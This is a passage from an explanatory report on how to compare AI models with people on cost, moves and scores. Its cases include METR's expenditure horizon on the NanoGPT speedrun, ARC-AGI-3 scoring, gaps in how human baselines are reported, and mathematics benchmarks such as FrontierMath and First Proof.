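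The same curves also show the relative cost of reaching a particular score. If the human score rises evenly between the rows, a person needs $400 to reach 45 points and the agent needs $100. To reach 60 points, the person needs about $750 and the agent needs $2,000, so no single cost ratio applies to both scores.

METR tried this out in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated the cost of human progress in two ways. Two leading contributors put the work behind six of their improvements at about 140 hours, for a total speedup of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model that judged the effort behind every contribution arrived at about 10 hours per 1%, which METR multiplied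 by 1.58 because the model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own. That gives about 16 hours, and

16 hours × $150 an hour = $2,400

which METR rounds to $2,500 per 1% improvement.

Six AI models then worked alone from the record of March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR re-ran their solutions to check that the improvements were real. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and with $3,300, both it and the human contributors would have achieved a speedup of about 1.3%.

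The horizon depends heavily on the human rate, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human rate changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest rate GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten, so a small change in the slope of the human line can move the crossing point far. The size of the speedup the agents found is more reliable than the dollar figure.

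Experiments on rented chips made up about 70% to 90% of the agents' costs in most runs, so a token budget would have left most of the spending uncontrolled. METR ignored people's computing costs, which seems reasonable. The two contributors had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for 25 records between them, or about $240 to $320 per record, compared with about $3,500 of labour per record at METR's wage. METR's figures also count improvements that the contest might not accept. A review by the contest's maintainer suggests that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would qualify.

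The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR left out the newest models of the time, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* suggests that the omission matters a lot. It covers a related contest to reduce the number of training steps, which started at 3,290 steps and has a human record of 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed only 8%. Fable 5 ran for 8.7 days and GPT-5.5 for 1.1, but Fable 5 had already closed about 41% of the gap after 24 hours. These results are measured in steps, so they don't provide an expenditure horizon.

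If a model beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. METR notes that the relative cost of reaching a fixed score can still be used in that case. If a result costs $20 with an agent and $300 in human labour, the agent is 15 times cheaper, whether or not people could eventually do better.

### Is AI work getting more expensive?

Longer time horizons would be less useful if each new model also needed a much larger budget to reach them. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), tried to measure this with an hourly cost:

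hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon

A model's hourly cost is its cost per hour that a human would need for the task. If a model has a two-hour time horizon and running it on a task of that length costs $10, its hourly cost is $5, however long the model takes. Ord estimated these costs from a METR chart that shows the time horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. At their most economical, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, but they became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while human engineers cost at least $120 an hour. Ord concluded that there was moderate evidence of exponentially rising hourly costs.

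A later analysis of METR's data found no such rise. For successful runs on tasks near each model's 50% horizon, recent leading models cost about 3% as much as people, and this cost ratio had not increased from one generation to the next. The time horizon doubled about every three months, whether the models had no cost limit or a limit as low as 1/32 of the human cost.

The disagreement arises mainly because the chart Ord used shows spending limits, not the cost of a typical task. Raising the limit lengthens a model's estimated horizon partly because the model can then finish a few very long, expensive tasks. Ord's method divides the limit those tasks require by a much shorter horizon. GPT-5, for example, needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its median cost when it succeeded at tasks of that length was $1.29. Ord also warned that the prices for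 OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why higher spending on a model is weak evidence that the model is becoming more expensive relative to a person. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour. A model that spends $3 on a one-hour task and $6 on a two-hour task has doubled its spending, but it still costs 3% as much as the person. Progress would depend on unsustainable spending only if that percentage kept growing. Redwood Research illustrates this argument about what to measure with invented data, so it isn't evidence of how costs have actually changed.

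The later analysis is better evidence on the trend because it uses the cost of individual runs. The 3% figure is less reliable because it leaves out failed runs, and a model at its 50% horizon fails half the time. If failures cost as much as successes, the true figure is about 6%, plus the cost of telling successful runs from failed ones. The analysis also found no general upward trend when it included failures, although some reasoning models looked noticeably more expensive.

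### The price of a correct answer

The Soohak study provides a simple example of a cost comparison. Each of team B's five members received $340, and the team got 30 answers right:

5 × $340 ÷ 30 = $1,700 ÷ 30 ≈ $57 per correct answer

A model that uses all 81,920 tokens of the larger limit, at an assumed price of $10 per million, costs

81,920 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.82 per attempt

These two figures are not quite comparable, because the $57 includes the time team B spent on problems it didn't solve, while the $0.82 covers one attempt, right or wrong. One attempt at each of the 79 problems would cost about $65. If the model also got 30 right, each correct answer would cost $2.16, about a 26th of the human figure. If it got only ten right, each would cost about $6.50.

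Team B's pay is also not a market wage. The organisers set a flat fee of about $76 an hour, and people may accept it because they enjoy hard problems or want to compete. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, the team's 22.5 person-hours would have cost $3,375, or $112.50 per correct answer. Neither figure includes the cost of finding participants or would be enough to hire a specialist for a problem that takes a week.

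ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) shows that the human cost depends heavily on what is included. ARC Prize paid the people who tested its puzzle games $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games per session, which comes to $12.78 per game before bonuses. Most of that pays for their time and willingness to take part. The energy a tester's brain used during the whole session would cost about 0.6 cents if bought as electricity. An employer would want the payment figure, while someone comparing the energy efficiency of brains and computers would want something closer to the electricity figure.

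The assumed price of $10 per million tokens is for generated tokens and would be far too high for a count that includes everything an agent reads. At that price, a run that used 50 million tokens would cost $500, but AISI's runs, which had a 50-million-token limit, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Some of them probably stopped before reaching the limit, and providers often charge less for conversation that the model re-reads.

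Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, proposes reporting cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost tends to fall and then rise as the budget grows. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time when an attempt costs $1, 25% when it costs $5 and 30% when it costs $20. The cost per success is then $50, $20 and about $67, respectively. The $1 budget cuts off attempts that would have succeeded with more money, and the extra spending at $20 goes mostly to attempts that still fail. The model's highest score and lowest cost per success come from different budgets, so quoting them together would make the model look better than it is at either budget.

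AI cost figures date quickly because providers change their prices and new models often need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), for example, claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Human wages change much more slowly, so an old cost comparison will usually make AI look too expensive for work it could already do. The cost of the best available performance may not fall, since developers may keep spending more to reach it.

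### Counting moves

*ARC-AGI-3* compares people with machines by counting moves rather than money or time. Each key press or click sent to the game counts as one action, while reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model are not counted. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this count as a standardised measure because a player who works out the rules quickly needs fewer moves than one who tries everything.

The human baseline for each ARC-AGI-3 level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of players did. If five people finish a level in 8, 10, 12, 20 and 45 actions, the baseline is 12. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, which would make the baseline 10. A model that takes 15 actions scores (12 ÷ 15)², or 64%, under the current rule and (10 ÷ 15)², or 44%, under the old one. ARC Prize's *Measuring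 Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded lucky early choices. The change is sensible, although it sets an easier target.

Later levels carry more weight, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 a weight of 5. Here is a model that finishes four levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
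|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The model completed 80% of the levels, but its score for the game is 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32%. A model can score up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the baseline, but a model that finishes only four of these five levels cannot score more than 10 ÷ 15, or 67%, for the game.

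A score of 100% is a higher standard than the average tester met. The baseline leaves out people who failed the level, and on the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 human attempts (42%) finished the whole game. The private games that ARC Prize uses for official scores are harder. However, the testers earned a bonus for completing games, not for using fewer moves. An extra click takes almost no effort, so many testers probably experimented more than they needed to.

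GPT-6 Astra's results in September show that the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. In ARC Prize's tests, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline, which represents a typical successful player, on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. But its best-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. That is roughly 27 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid a person to attempt one. A fairer comparison would use the human cost per completed game, which is about $35 including the bonus, assuming the 42% completion rate from the public games. Astra is still nearly ten times as expensive by that measure.

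Those results also depend on the software around the model. That run scored 99.9% with software that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard software, where the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, Astra's best score was 62.7%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software for the higher score. That fairly explains the 37-point difference, but 62.7% was already far above the under 1% that leading models had scored in March.

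Spending more did not raise Astra's score either. With the standard software, the highest reasoning effort gave the best score and the lowest cost, $26,098. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% and cost $38,166. Reasoning effort is a poor substitute for budget when plotting a capability curve, because a model that uses less reasoning per move may need many more moves.

The number of moves also depends on how the game looks to the player. *DiG-bench* (2026) includes an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which use short strings instead of a coloured grid. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the private games at launch, completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text versions could not reproduce the spatial logic exactly, and public games are easier than private ones. Even so, the result suggests that part of the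 human lead in moves came from reading the grid rather than from working out the rules faster.

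## Reporting a comparison and recognising when it has expired

The way a task is presented can change people's scores as much as it changes models' scores. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on 960 questions about images. When the image appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards, online participants averaged 66.9%. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they averaged 81.0%. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the first average but only six beat the second, so a claim that a model is "above human level" on such a benchmark means little without the viewing time.

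### What evaluators leave out

Readers can rarely find out how a human baseline was measured. In an audit published in November 2026, Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced visual benchmarks, and 52 had no human baseline. Of the other 49, 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues call this a gap in documentation, since the original studies may have been well run. But missing documentation makes surprising results hard to explain. The published human accuracy on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, is 98.95%. On a sample of 96 V\* questions with two answer options each, Kang and colleagues' participants scored at most 60.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. They saw the images at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to make out. V\* is the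 one benchmark whose developers reported the screen resolution, but that detail alone isn't enough to explain the 38-point difference.

AI developers' own reports have similar gaps. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard has 28 criteria. Those for human baselines cover the participant details mentioned earlier, how evaluators got people to do their best, and how the human test differed from the model's. Those for the model include its exact version, the number of runs, and the prompts, tools and other methods used to get good answers from it.

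Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard, which they had helped write. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included a full description of how the developer got answers from the model. Results for individual tests were worse, with the Gemini report meeting at most five of the 19 applicable criteria on any one test.

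The developers can't be blamed for not meeting a standard that didn't exist yet, and they may report more now. But Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports of the time, so typical practice in 2025 was probably worse.

The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human expert scores from other studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Their addition makes the results much easier to interpret, but the comparison on the virology test is unfair to people, because the experts had to identify every correct option while the model had to pick only one. This difference greatly affects scores on that test. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one option, but o3 led by 44% to 35% when they had to identify every correct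 one.

### Whose run, and which million tokens

A model's name and score aren't enough to identify a result either. Epoch AI once got a FrontierMath score that differed from the one OpenAI reported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* can only list possible reasons: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more test-time compute or a different selection of problems.

A token budget also needs a rule for which tokens count. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the standard set-up stops a model at 1 million tokens, including input. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate set of unsolved problems on which models also get 1 million tokens, but only output counts. The agent in the earlier example, which writes 25,000 tokens and reads 1,225,000, would exceed the first limit but use only 2.5% of the second.

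Readers should also know who has seen the problems. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and their solutions, in the original version of Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 and ten of the 20, so there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped the model.

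### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a developer announces that "the model beats mathematicians". The claim comes from this invented study:

| What to report | In this study | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 research mathematicians, mostly working outside the problems' fields | They were specialists in these problems |
| Recruitment | Emails to two departments; 12 of 90 people accepted | They were a random sample of the profession |
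| Tasks | 20 unpublished graduate-level problems with numerical answers | The test covered research and proofs |
| Time and tools | Five hours, working alone, with internet and computer algebra but no AI; flat fee of $500 | They had as long as they needed |
| Human scores | Mean of 7, ranging from 2 to 12 | All of them did worse than the model |
| Model | Exact version, tested in October 2026 | It was the version now on sale |
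| Budget | 1 million tokens per problem, counting input and output; Python but no internet | The model had the same resources as the people |
| Attempts | Four runs, with a mean of 9 problems solved | The score came from one run, or from the best one |

A defensible version would read, "In October 2026, the model solved an average of 9 of 20 graduate-level problems over four runs, with up to 1 million tokens per problem. Twelve research mathematicians, most of them working outside their own fields, averaged 7 in five hours without AI, and three of them solved more than 9."

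The last clause matters because "beats mathematicians" is false for a quarter of the people tested. The original claim also omits how the scores were summarised. If the 12 mathematicians solved 15 different problems between them, they could claim to have beaten the model by 15 to 9. That would be equally misleading, because it compares their combined total with the model's average for a single run.

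A headline has no room for all this, but "the model outscored nine of 12 mathematicians on a five-hour test" is short enough, provided readers can easily find the table. That claim still applies only to these 20 problems, and a different selection could reverse a lead of two.

### How a comparison expires

The rewritten claim includes a month because the model's side of a comparison goes out of date quickly. The mathematicians' scores will still describe those 12 people a year later, but the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

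FrontierMath's Tier 4 shows how quickly this can happen. Professors and postdocs wrote most of its problems, typically after weeks of work on a small research question. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch had written on its website that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades. Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

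The first and last scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 31 unchanged. The corrections can't explain the rise, though. At launch, all the models' runs together had solved only three Tier 4 problems, so they had solved at most three of the 31 unchanged ones. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the new version, so it missed at most one of the unchanged ones.

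The human baselines from the 2025 competition at MIT are out of date because models have improved and many FrontierMath problems have changed. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, also from Epoch AI, repeats that figure. The June revision addressed errors in 42%.

Corrections to a benchmark problem are much easier to apply to models' results than to people's. When Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026, it re-marked the models' saved answers to one and ran the strongest models again on the other. Organisers can re-mark people's answers too if they have kept them. But if a problem's wording has changed, they would have to bring back the same people, who have already seen the old version.

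A finding that people beat the best models on a test can become false with the next release. A finding that a model beat a particular group of people lasts longer, because it remains true of that model and its successors will usually do at least as well. A reader in late 2026 should therefore be especially sceptical of a 2025 study that found people ahead, unless someone has repeated it with current models.

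Repeating a comparison often takes little work, since the organisers only need the original problems, the marking rule and the human scores. But repeating it doesn't help once models solve nearly everything, because the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a much better one. Similarly, METR's time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its early-2026 tasks. Publishing the problems with their answers also spoils a test, since later models may have learned the answers in training.

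### Problems that mathematicians have already solved

Evaluators testing stronger models on mathematics have mostly stopped asking people to sit the same test. The First Proof project instead uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its third batch, described in *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), each system had one attempt per problem with no human help. Referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that two or three referees scored each solution from −1 to 1, and that an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

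The results of 14 October 2026 were:

| System | Models used | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, which is another reason to report the software as well as the model. ProofCouncil solved two more than Astra, but its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra.

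These results also show how quickly a verdict can become outdated. In June, Nature reported that the AI systems tested on the second batch had not matched the skills of top mathematicians. The best system then solved six or seven of the ten problems, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). By First Proof's count, both ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model solved two more problems in October than in June, at lower cost. Each batch has only ten problems, and the problems differed between batches, so this is weak evidence of how much the systems improved. But it is enough to make the June verdict a poor description of the systems available in October.

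Neither batch had a human score. First Proof accepts only problems that mathematicians have already solved, so "people got 10 out of 10" would be true by construction. Each problem's author worked in their own field, on a question they had chosen, for as long as they liked. Very few mathematicians, if any, could have solved all ten problems, and nobody knows how many a typical one would solve in 24 hours. ProofCouncil's score of nine is therefore not evidence that it is slightly worse than a mathematician.

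The remaining human baseline is proof that people can solve the problems, along with mathematicians' standards for a good solution. In the second batch, a proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which journals call acceptance with minor revisions. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. The published referee reports cover only the AI solutions. Mixing the authors' proofs in with the AI solutions, without names, would show how the same referees rate human writing.

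This method does not measure human time, cost or failure. As a rough substitute for the first batch, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) suggests that an academic department with the right specialisms could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. That sounds plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Refereeing also takes a lot of expert time. In October, 30 experts spent two days on at most 45 solutions, or about 1.3 working days per solution. Each batch of problems can be used only once, because First Proof publishes the solutions afterwards. It plans the next batch for January 2027.

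### Problems that nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) needs no referees and uses problems without known answers. Its 68 conjectures are drawn from the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

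Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and keeps those results separate from the score. A third count, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI:

| What counts | Solved | Share of 68 |
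|---|---|---|
| Astra's benchmark run | 2 | 3% |
| All of Epoch's attempts with Astra | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone's solution, by 29 October 2026 | 17 | 25% |

The counts measure different things. Astra's three extra solutions each cost at least $363, so the benchmark's $300 limit would have ruled them out. Epoch spent over $220,000, about 11 times the cost of the benchmark run, to raise the count from two to five. Many of the 17 came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs in October. The 17 show what AI and mathematicians could do by then, but they can't be used to rank models because they weren't produced under a common budget.

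Every conjecture was open in August 2026, so the human score was zero by construction. A model that solves none therefore only matches the human record, while solving even one is something no mathematician had done. There is also no figure for the hours people spent on these problems. Some Erdős problems have attracted generations of specialists and others hardly anyone. Partly to address this unevenness, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, selected these 68 on the condition that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. His judgement is a useful guide to importance and difficulty, but it can't replace a record of who tried and for how long.

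The $300 budget would mean little for a person. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, it buys two hours, and nobody would expect a mathematician to settle an open conjecture in that time. The benchmark also requires proofs in Lean, which mathematicians don't normally have to write, so a model could find a proof and still fail. OpenAI's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

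This test will also expire as its open problems are solved. Epoch's remedy is to drop any conjecture solved before a new model's training data ends, and compare all models on the rest. If that data ended on 29 October, 51 conjectures would remain. Astra would score zero on them, because both of the conjectures it solved would be dropped. A new model that solved just one of the 51 would appear to have overtaken Astra, even though Astra had solved two from the original set.
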